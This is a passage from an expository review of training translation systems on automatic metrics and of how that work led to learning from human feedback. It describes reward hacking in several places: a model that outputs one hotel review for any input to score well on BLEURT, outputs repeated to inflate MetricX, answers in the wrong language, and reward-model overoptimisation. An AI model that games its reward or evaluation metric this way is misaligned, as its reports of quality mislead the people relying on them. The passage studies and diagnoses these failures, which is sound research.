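The team also replaced the BLEU part of its initial reward with a learned metric, and found that instructions built from a few templates generalised poorly. The gains were small. On a learned quality score from 0 to 1, sentence translation into English rose from 0.732 to 0.741, and translation out of English from 0.611 to 0.616. The team reports no entropy measurements and no scores for GRPO, so it is unclear how much each remedy contributed.

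A sharper distribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain, and higher entropy is not better in itself. In Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve either way. When Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on the narrow set, entropy fell slightly while mathematics accuracy collapsed. Sharpening helps when the model's most probable outputs are good, but it makes other outputs harder to sample.

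### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Even a correct reward may mostly make a model better at finding answers it could already produce. To test this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is

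$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because among the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with correct reasoning. In contrast, training on a stronger model's answers extended the range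 of problems a model could solve.

These results apply to open models and training methods from early 2025. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration and interaction over several turns might achieve more.

Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from sparse rewards, which credit only a fully correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem. A sparse reward raised its success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%, while a dense reward, with partial credit for five steps of the solution, raised it to 92.2%. Some of the model's solutions combined these steps in new ways. In a simpler task, a model had to produce a film quotation that it initially gave about 0.5% of the time. The sparse reward raised this to 10% and the dense one to nearly 50%.

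This shows that partial credit can make a rare behaviour common, but not that it can create a new ability. At a success rate of 3.9%, the untrained model would have a more than 99% chance of solving the competition problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve the problem. The dense reward also required someone to know the steps in advance.

Clay and colleagues came closer to testing a model whose outputs never include the correct answer. They first trained the model away from that answer until it appeared in none of 128 samples. When then trained with the dense reward, the model learned many of the intermediate steps but still never reached the answer.

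## Optimising a metric until it stops measuring quality

Even an informative metric agrees only partly with human judgement, so training a model to raise the metric's score can also teach it to produce outputs that the metric overrates. The score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. Evaluating the finished system with the same metric, or a related one, therefore overstates its quality. Researchers call this distortion metric interference.

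Over-optimising a metric is less of a danger in speech recognition because a recording usually has one correct transcript. Even so, training on word errors did no better on new speech than training on phone errors. Translation researchers encountered the problem early because a sentence has many good translations.

### One system tuned to many metrics

By 2010, several metrics matched human judgements better than BLEU did, and tuning systems on them seemed a natural next step. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) tested this by using minimum error rate training to tune a Chinese–English and an Arabic–English system separately on each of more than a dozen metrics or versions of metrics.

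One of these was METEOR, which matches the words of a translation with those of the reference, including synonyms and words with the same stem. It combines precision $P$, the matched share of the translation, with recall $R$, the matched share of the reference:

$$F_\alpha = \frac{P R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}$$

A further factor penalises differences in word order. The standard setting, $\alpha = 0.8$, gives recall much more weight than precision and so favours longer output. Suppose the reference has 20 words. A translation of 20 words with 14 matches has $F = 0.70$ for any $\alpha$. A translation of 26 words with 16 matches gets 0.75 with $\alpha = 0.8$ and just under 0.70 with $\alpha = 0.5$, so the longer translation scores higher only under the standard setting.

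The table gives some of the Chinese–English test scores. TER counts the edits needed per 100 reference words, so lower is better.

| Tuned for | BLEU | TER | METEOR, $\alpha = 0.8$ | METEOR, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 76.75 | 43.29 | 43.10 |
| TER | 28.81 | 71.33 | 38.65 | 41.76 |
| METEOR, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 30.04 | 84.74 | 44.68 | 42.99 |
| METEOR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 31.98 | 74.94 | 42.75 | 43.86 |

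Each system did best on the metric it was tuned for, except on BLEU, where the difference was small and could be due to chance. Output tuned for standard METEOR needed eight more edits per 100 words than output tuned for BLEU. Tuning for a version of METEOR that weights precision and recall equally removed this increase.

Cer and colleagues then paid online workers to compare translations of 200 sentences per language. Most systems were hard to tell apart, and only three of the 25 published comparisons reached significance at the 5% level, when about one would do so by chance. For Chinese, workers preferred the system tuned for BLEU over the one tuned for TERp, an extended version of TER, in 57.5% of cases, although earlier studies had found that TERp matched human judgements better than BLEU did. Another system was tuned for a version of METEOR fitted to human rankings. Workers preferred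 it over the TERp system in 60% of cases for Chinese, but over the BLEU system in only 38% of cases for Arabic.

A metric that agrees well with people is therefore not always a good target for tuning. Researchers measure agreement on the output of existing systems, while tuning searches for new output that scores higher. Cer and colleagues also pointed out that a better metric helps only if the system can exploit it. For example, TER penalises moving a phrase only lightly, but their phrase-based systems seemed unable to make use of this.

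Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011), in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, found that the metric TESLA-M did improve on BLEU. TESLA-M weights recall as heavily as standard METEOR does, recognises synonyms, and gives little weight to function words such as "the" and "of". Twelve judges ranked English translations of 200 sentences. The table compares tuning for TESLA-M with tuning for BLEU.

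| Source language | BLEU score, tuned for BLEU | BLEU score, tuned for TESLA-M | Judges preferred BLEU tuning (%) | Judges preferred TESLA-M tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 52.4 | 50.1 | 29.1 | 52.1 |
| Spanish | 56.4 | 52.5 | 31.0 | 50.6 |
| German | 49.6 | 45.6 | 28.1 | 36.9 |

The German result is the weakest, since the judges of that language pair agreed with each other little more than chance would predict.

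The preferred translations were also longer, averaging 26.6 words against 22.4 for the BLEU-tuned system and 22 for human translations. Liu and colleagues read these longer translations and found no tendency towards wordiness. The BLEU-tuned system often dropped small words, as in "for interest on debt of the state". A system can therefore match the average length of the references and still omit words. But the experiment changed the weight on recall, the treatment of synonyms and the treatment of function words together, so we cannot tell which change the judges preferred, or whether they just preferred longer sentences.

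### Google's 2016 translation system

Google's researchers faced the same question with a much stronger system, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They trained networks with cross-entropy until they converged, then refined them with reinforcement learning on a sentence-level variant of BLEU. People who knew both languages rated English–French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The neural results come from ensembles of eight networks.

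| Translation | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points and left the human score practically unchanged. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one had raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human score by 0.59. At that rate, the 0.81-point BLEU gain would have added about 0.14 to the human score.

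The researchers thought that the sample and the BLEU gain might both be too small to show a difference, or that BLEU might not match what the raters valued. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but its result led Google to leave reinforcement learning out of the experiments on its much larger production data.

Part of the BLEU gain could also be achieved by adjusting the beam search instead. With a plain beam search, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. After the researchers adjusted the search to correct for length and penalise untranslated source words, reinforcement learning raised BLEU only from 31.4 to 32.2. For English–German, single networks gained about 0.4 points on the development set but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set.

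A year earlier, judges had preferred Shen and colleagues' MRT translations to likelihood-trained ones, but BLEU had also risen much more in those experiments than in Google's. Google's result therefore casts doubt only on small gains from training a strong system on BLEU.

### A hotel review for every source sentence

BLEU's weaknesses led researchers to develop metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, which start from a pretrained language model and are trained to predict human ratings of translations. They can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference, but their errors are harder to predict than BLEU's.

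Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for such errors by training translation models on the metrics. They started with likelihood-trained models for six language directions and continued with MRT, using a different metric as the reward in each run. Most runs stayed stable, but when they trained the English–German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative.

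The model had learned to ignore its input. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and staff and contains a word that does not exist. For another 386, it produced the same text with one letter capitalised. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a wish for constant sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation.

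They measured the damage by the entropy of the outputs. Human translations of the test set had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences. The damaged model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the value for about 96 different sentences used equally often.

The translation data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's training data had a related bias. A second metric, BARTScore, failed differently because it rates text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and repetitive text gets a high probability. The German–English model trained on BARTScore produced the same long string of "Mallorca!" for 141 test sentences.

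Adding likelihood training prevented the collapse. When cross-entropy made up 40% to 60% of the loss, the learned metrics improved and the word-based ones held steady. This is expected because cross-entropy on the reference rises steeply if the model gives all its probability to a hotel review. Averaging BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the two texts' word representations, also prevented the collapse, and entropy returned to 11.55 bits.

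Using BLEURT and COMET together as the reward raised scores on COMET and on UniTE, a third learned metric, by about 14.5%. This gain is weak evidence of better translation, because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE starts from the same pretrained model as COMET. Yan and colleagues evaluated the remedies only with metrics.

Optimising BLEURT does not always cause a collapse. A 2026 experiment used GRPO to train a larger model on the same version of BLEURT, and translation from English into seven languages, including German, improved according to a separate judge. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference prevented the collapse.

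### Selecting outputs by COMET

A metric can distort an evaluation even when no model is trained on it. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system generates several translations, scores each with a metric that uses the others as references, and outputs the one with the best average score. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 20 candidates per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter translation model. The table shows English–Chinese results. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, chrF measures overlap in short character sequences, and MetricX is a learned metric on which lower is better.

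| Selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| By chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| By COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| By BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Selecting by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. MetricX also improved, although it was not used for selection. In three of the four language pairs, selecting by COMET raised BLEURT, and selecting by BLEURT raised COMET. For English–Chinese, the two metrics disagreed.

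The conflict between COMET and chrF came from about a third of the sentences, while the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63%. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. In ordinary comparisons between systems, a gap that large would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores. Language models used as judges had the problem too. Selecting translations by Prometheus 2's rating raised that rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered both COMET and chrF.

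Using a metric to choose training data did less harm. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translations selected from 10 million with a learned metric. When they used CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, the model scored better on all nine metrics, including chrF and BLEU, than one trained on a random sample. The improvement was probably real, but each filter gave the best score on the metric it used, so the scores could not show which filter was best.

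MBR has a built-in limit that reinforcement learning lacks. MBR can select an output only if it is among the 20 candidates, so it can make any output at most 20 times as frequent. A hotel review that the model writes once in a million samples would appear at most once in 50,000 translations. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, MRT raised one such text to 23% of all output.

The effect appeared in the 2024 shared task of WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. A system that used COMET to select its output ranked first in all 11 language pairs on the organisers' automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. The organisers' automatic ranking combined MetricX with a larger version of CometKiwi, neither of which the system had used to select its output.

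Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations from a system that made no use of COMET. For the system under suspicion, the predicted score then replaces the real one. They tested it on the WMT data with soft pairwise accuracy, which for each pair of systems is

$$1 - \lvert p_{\mathrm{human}} - p_{\mathrm{metric}} \rvert$$

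The two $p$-values measure how clearly people and the metric favour one system over the other. If the human value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.30, the pair scores 0.72.

| Method | All pairs with the COMET-selected system | Pairs with strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference overall and a small difference among strong systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all other systems reached 0.8656, but Pombal and colleagues found it by comparing results on the same test data. COMET did slightly better than MetricX even though COMET had selected the output, so replacing it with a single different metric would not have helped.

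### Gaps in quality estimators

Reference translations are scarce for most languages, so developers who want to train on untranslated text use quality estimators, which compare a translation only with its source. *Mending the Holes* lists faults that such estimators miss. The table gives MetricX scores for faulty outputs in an English–Chinese task, here on a scale from −25 to 0 where higher is better.

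| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 |
| Chinese translation with an invented addition | −2.05 |

Writing the translation twice raises its MetricX score because MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, which it takes from the same input. The second copy looks like a perfectly matching reference. A model with half a billion parameters eventually repeated the translation in every output, but the larger models never did.

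The researchers then trained a translation model with 8 billion parameters by GRPO, adding two checks to MetricX. The first identifies the output's language and gives the lowest possible reward if it is wrong. The second aligns the words of source and translation and computes an F1 score, the balanced average of precision and recall, so that both omissions and additions cost something. The reward is

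$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \mathrm{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,\mathrm{F1}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the source and translation each have 20 words and 18 of them align, so F1 is 0.90. Adding ten invented words to the translation would lower precision to 0.60 and F1 to 0.72, which would take 3.6 points off the score. That is more than any difference between the faulty outputs in the table above.

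In the next table, spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. xCOMET is a learned metric, and the researchers gave output in the wrong language the minimum score. Both metrics cover translation from seven languages.

| Reward | Wrong language (%) | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67 | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43 | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
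| MetricX and language check | 3.96 | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full reward | 4.44 | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check alone repaired most of the damage, but the translations were still too long (the references averaged 62.0 tokens). spBLEU remained below its starting value, while xCOMET rose above its own. Anyone selecting by xCOMET alone would have chosen this version over the full reward.

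The researchers' choice of a weight of 20 also favoured spBLEU over xCOMET and MetricX. As they raised the weight from 0 to 20, spBLEU on their validation data improved from 12.88 to 19.71, while xCOMET fell from 73.58 to 72.53 and MetricX also worsened. They trusted spBLEU more because training had not optimised it.

People also preferred the model trained with the full reward to the starting model. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they chose the trained model in 42% of comparisons and the starting model in 24%, with ties in 34%. For English–Kannada, they chose the trained model in 51% and the starting model in 10%, with ties in 39%. This supports the method as a whole, but the comparison did not include the model without word alignment, so it does not show whether people would agree with spBLEU or with xCOMET.

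In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before they translate, and closed a similar gap by adding BLEU to the quality reward. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only quality reward, BLEU fell quickly as the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Both metrics rose when the quality reward was the sum of BLEU and COMET.

That outcome follows partly from the reward, which now included both metrics. Ye and colleagues compare systems by the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi. On this measure, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.62 on familiar subject areas, ahead of GPT-5 at 66.05. Interference alone could explain this half-point lead, since GPT-5 never trained on these metrics.

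### Rewards that compare a group of translations

GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of outputs, so a reward model has to rank similar translations correctly. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that language models scoring translations one at a time often give the top score to several of different quality, and these ties give GRPO no learning signal.

The group-relative reward model takes all the candidate translations together, generates a written comparison, ranks them and then scores them. Its ranking matched the evaluation data on 64.4% of pairs, against 48.6% for a similar model that scored each translation separately. On a set of difficult idioms and slang, the figures were 73.9% and 38.4%. The 38.4% is below half because ties count as errors.

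They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter translation model with several rewards. A separate language model used reference translations to judge the results.

| Reward | Chinese–English, BLEURT | Chinese–English, judge | English to seven languages, BLEURT | English to seven languages, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training) | 67.07 | 85.50 | 57.14 | 65.71 |
| BLEURT | 68.71 | 88.21 | 66.55 | 82.00 |
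| CometKiwi | 68.69 | 88.78 | 61.44 | 75.40 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 68.06 | 88.86 | 56.53 | 64.93 |
| Language model, one translation at a time | 68.63 | 89.01 | 27.53 | 8.15 |
| Group-relative reward model | 67.41 | 89.85 | 64.65 | 83.86 |

For Chinese–English, every reward helped and the differences between them were small. For translation out of English, training with the reward model that scored one translation at a time lowered the judge's score from 65.71 to 8.15, because the policy began to answer in English. The Bradley–Terry model caused the same problem to a lesser degree. Chinese–English scores could not have revealed this problem, because English was the correct output language in that test.

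The group-relative model was also trained only on Chinese and English, but still penalised output in the wrong language. BLEURT came within two points of it on the judge's scale. Yang and colleagues report no human evaluation of these trained translators, so the small lead depends on the judge's scores.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based on rank also has a weakness, because the best translation in a group gets a positive advantage even if every translation is bad. By contrast, under the reward in *Mending the Holes*, if every translation in a group were in the wrong language, each would receive −25 and GRPO would reinforce none of them.

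### Reward-model overoptimisation

In chatbot training, the same problem is called reward-model overoptimisation. The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained the policy against a proxy.

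The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second method trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ gold score peaks at a distance of $d = 2$ from the starting policy and returns to zero at $d = 4$. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

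DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its output quality shows a similar rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reported in 2024 that quality under DPO and related losses often declined as the KL divergence grew, sometimes before the first pass through the data ended. In the later experiments by Pipano and colleagues, DPO's win rate fell over repeated passes, which fits this pattern.

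The translation results resemble these curves, but the parallel is only an analogy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton designed their experiments to have a gold score at every step. Translation studies usually use a second metric instead, and when the two metrics diverge, either may be wrong.

### When a second metric is a real check

Almost any second metric can detect gross failures. BERTScore turned negative when the model trained on BLEURT produced hotel reviews, even though both metrics build on the pretrained model BERT and their scores usually move together.

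Subtler errors are more likely to escape a related metric. Learned metrics share pretrained models and human ratings, so they can overrate the same translations. Suppose $k$ metrics have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

With four metrics and $\rho = 0.2$, averaging removes 60% of the variance. With $\rho = 0.8$ it removes 15%, and adding more metrics cannot raise this above 20%. Optimisation makes this worse because it searches for outputs that all the metrics overrate.

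Experiments with reward models are consistent with this reasoning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some errors remained because every member made them. An ensemble helps more where biases point in opposite directions, as they did for verbose and concise solutions in *One Bias After Another*.

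Word-overlap metrics make different errors from learned ones, so a fall in their scores is a useful warning, but it doesn't show the cause. BLEU fell by two to four points when Liu and colleagues tuned for TESLA-M, yet people preferred the result. In the WMT data, chrF agreed with people far less than COMET did, even on output from the system that used COMET to choose its translations. A fall in chrF or BLEU is therefore a reason to have people check whether the translations have become worse.

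Newer metrics may widen the choice. *PEAR* (2026) describes a quality estimator that compares two translations directly and predicts how much better one is. Its scores overlap less with those of other leading metrics, and it outperforms versions of itself that score one translation at a time. Low overlap is useful only if the metric also agrees with human judgments, since random scores would have low overlap too. *PEAR* is still trained on the same WMT ratings as many other metrics, so it may share errors from those ratings.

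A metric also loses much of its value as a check once developers add it to the reward. After Ye and colleagues had trained on BLEU and COMET, a rise in both no longer ruled out interference. The language check in *Mending the Holes* is safer in this respect, because it tests a single requirement and a high quality score cannot make up for failing it. The check does not measure the quality of translations that are in the right language. The most independent evidence of their quality in that study came from human comparisons, which covered two of its 1,414 language directions.

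## How translation research led into learning from human feedback

People can judge a translation without a reference and without a learned metric's blind spots, but their judgements are slow to collect and often inconsistent. Between 2016 and 2018, translation researchers studied whether a system could learn from these judgements anyway. OpenAI researchers began tuning language models on human comparisons in 2019, and their papers cite some of this work.

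### One score for one translation

A user of a translation service sees a single translation and can say how good it is, but usually cannot supply a better one or rate a hundred alternatives. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, adapted expected-error training to it, citing Och's work on minimum error rate training (MERT) among their starting points. The system samples one translation $\tilde y$ of the source sentence $x$, receives a loss $\Delta(\tilde y)$ between 0 (perfect) and 1, and changes its weights:

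$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\Delta(\tilde y)\,\Big(h(x,\tilde y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\big[h(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of component scores, $p_w$ is the system's current distribution over translations and $\eta$ is the step size. The bracket is the gradient of $\log p_w(\tilde y \mid x)$, so the update is a policy gradient step without a baseline. It pushes a translation with a loss of 0.6 down three times as hard as one with a loss of 0.2, and a perfect translation leaves $w$ unchanged.

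The experiment simulated user feedback with a loss of one minus BLEU, computed from references that the system never saw. A system trained on European Parliament debates used this feedback to learn to rerank its candidate translations of news commentary, and BLEU rose from 25.8 to 27.1. A system trained on translated news commentary reached 28.5. A method that learns by comparing two translations reached 27.3, but it needs two judged translations per sentence. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) then extended the approach to neural models.

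### Simulated raters

Human scores are less exact than BLEU. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) imitated this by distorting sentence-level BLEU before using it as a reward. They matched the random variation to that in human judgments of 7,200 translations, each judged by several people. With undistorted scores, one pass of training raised average sentence BLEU by 2.82 points for German–English and 1.08 for Chinese–English. The table shows how the distortions affected these gains.

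| Distortion | How it works | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | Rounds scores to a few levels | None with six or more levels; still at least one point with two |
| Random variation | Scatters scores around the true value | None at 20% of the human variance; about 30% smaller at 100% |
| Harsh or generous raters | Turns a score $s$ into $s^\rho$ | At most 10% smaller for most values of $\rho$; up to 35% smaller for the harshest raters |

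Random variation did the most harm, although it leaves the average gradient unchanged and only makes each update less accurate. Shared biases do not average out, yet training tolerated all but the most extreme harshness. Harshness changes the translations' scores without changing their order. The simulation did not include a bias towards particular kinds of translation, such as long ones, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the input.

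On new text, a training pass with undistorted scores improved BLEU by 1.82 and 0.86 points for the two language pairs, and a pass with reference translations improved it by 1.48 and 1.18. The comparison is biased towards the scores because the model had already seen over 95% of the training sentences with their references.

Real ratings proved harder to use. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues took 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop and tried to improve its translations of product titles. Learning from the ratings failed, and they learned from users' search behaviour instead.

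### Star ratings against pairwise comparisons

After this failure, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether ratings or pairwise comparisons are more useful. They selected 400 pairs of translations from TED talks, similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Some items appeared twice, to check whether each rater judged them the same way both times.

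The researchers then trained one reward model to predict the average rating and another, a Bradley–Terry model, to predict the comparisons. They used each reward model to train a German–English system with reinforcement learning, starting from 27.0 BLEU. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
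|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters, scores standardised for each rater | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Strength of the reward's rank correlation with translation edit rate | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after reinforcement learning | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Standardising helps because some raters mostly use the top of the scale and others mostly use the bottom. Raters' self-agreement did not differ statistically significantly between ratings and comparisons, so the two were about as reliable, and ratings produced the better reward model.

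Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that reliable feedback leads to better reward models and therefore better translation. Their controls support this only weakly. When they replaced the human judgements with BLEU scores, the rating-based reward still scored higher, by 28.2 to 27.8, so inconsistent human judgements cannot be the main reason for the difference. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51 but left BLEU at 28.1.

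Another possible cause, which they did not test, is that rewards learned with the Bradley–Terry loss need not be comparable across sentences. The loss stays the same if both translations of a sentence gain the same amount of reward, so the rewards for each sentence can include an arbitrary offset. The reinforcement learning subtracted a running average of rewards across sentences, which would leave these offsets in as noise. GRPO compares only outputs for the same input, which cancels the offsets, so the advantage of ratings may not carry over to it.

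### What the early papers on language models cite

Three papers on training language models with human feedback led to the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue and summarise texts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, improved the summaries with larger models and closer supervision of the people judging them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions.

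| Paper | Translation studies with human judgements | Studies with automatic or simulated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler | Nguyen and colleagues; MIXER; Google's 2016 system |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues; MIXER; Google's 2016 system; Bahdanau and colleagues |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues | Bahdanau and colleagues |
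| Rafailov and colleagues | Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler | MIXER |

Ouyang and colleagues make the clearest statement about influence, writing that the work on summarisation was "in turn influenced by" earlier uses of human feedback in translation, dialogue and other areas. Several of them had worked on the summarisation papers, so they were in a position to know.

None of the four papers cites Sokolov and colleagues, but there is an indirect chain of citations. Ziegler's and Rafailov's teams both cite Kreutzer and colleagues, who cite Sokolov's group, which cites Och.

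The papers by Ziegler, Stiennon and Rafailov cite no work on MERT, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), minimum risk training (MRT) or discriminative training in speech recognition. Ziegler's one speech reference is about choosing which examples to label. Stiennon's one speech reference is a 1977 report, cited for beam search.

Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Stiennon and colleagues discuss the translation study's finding that star ratings were about as reliable as comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues cite the study only as an example of learning rewards for translation. They chose comparisons because people in their own early experiments struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Stiennon and colleagues support the same choice with a study of dialogue evaluation. Both papers' tasks and raters differed from those in the translation study, so its result might not have held for them.

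Citations can also mislabel a source. Two of the papers cite Bahdanau and colleagues' translation study as work on human feedback, but Kreutzer and colleagues class it with studies that used simulated rewards.

Researchers may also know of earlier work that they don't cite. Christopher Manning, who co-wrote the DPO paper, had earlier worked on MERT with Daniel Cer and Dan Jurafsky, but the DPO paper does not mention MERT. Similar methods can also have a common source. Kreutzer's team took its pairwise reward model from a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games, and Ziegler's team followed the same study.

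The translation researchers noticed the new work quickly. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) objected that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences used for summarisation and language modelling. This overstates the case, because both OpenAI teams measured how often people agreed. In Ziegler's project, the researchers picked the same one of four outputs about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. In Stiennon's project, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures do not show whether ratings of the same texts would have been more reliable than preferences.

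### Ideas that appeared twice

Several parts of preference tuning closely match older methods that these papers do not cite. Ziegler's labellers chose the best of four outputs, and the reward model learned to maximise

$$\log \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{\,r(x,y_i)}}$$

where $y_b$ is the chosen output. This is the MMI objective over a list of four, with the reward as the log score.

The DPO gradient gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, as the MMI gradient does when there are two outputs. This similarity follows from the algebra. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

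Other parallels are only analogies. By 2002, speech engineers had used the constant $D$ and I-smoothing to limit how far a model moved from an already trained one. But Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams credit their KL penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to generate music and dialogue.

Ouyang and colleagues found that tuning on human feedback made GPT-3 worse at several standard tasks, including French–English translation. They greatly reduced these declines, without reducing labellers' preference for the model, by mixing in updates that raise the likelihood of pretraining text. Smoothing toward likelihood has a similar purpose, but it uses the task's correct outputs instead of pretraining text.

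Ziegler's team also found that old samples could be poor training data. In 71% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy whose reward model kept training on new samples to the one whose reward model had been trained only on the original model's output. New samples made no difference when the task was to continue a text in a given style. In speech recognition, Su and colleagues had found that results similarly depended on the source of the lattices.

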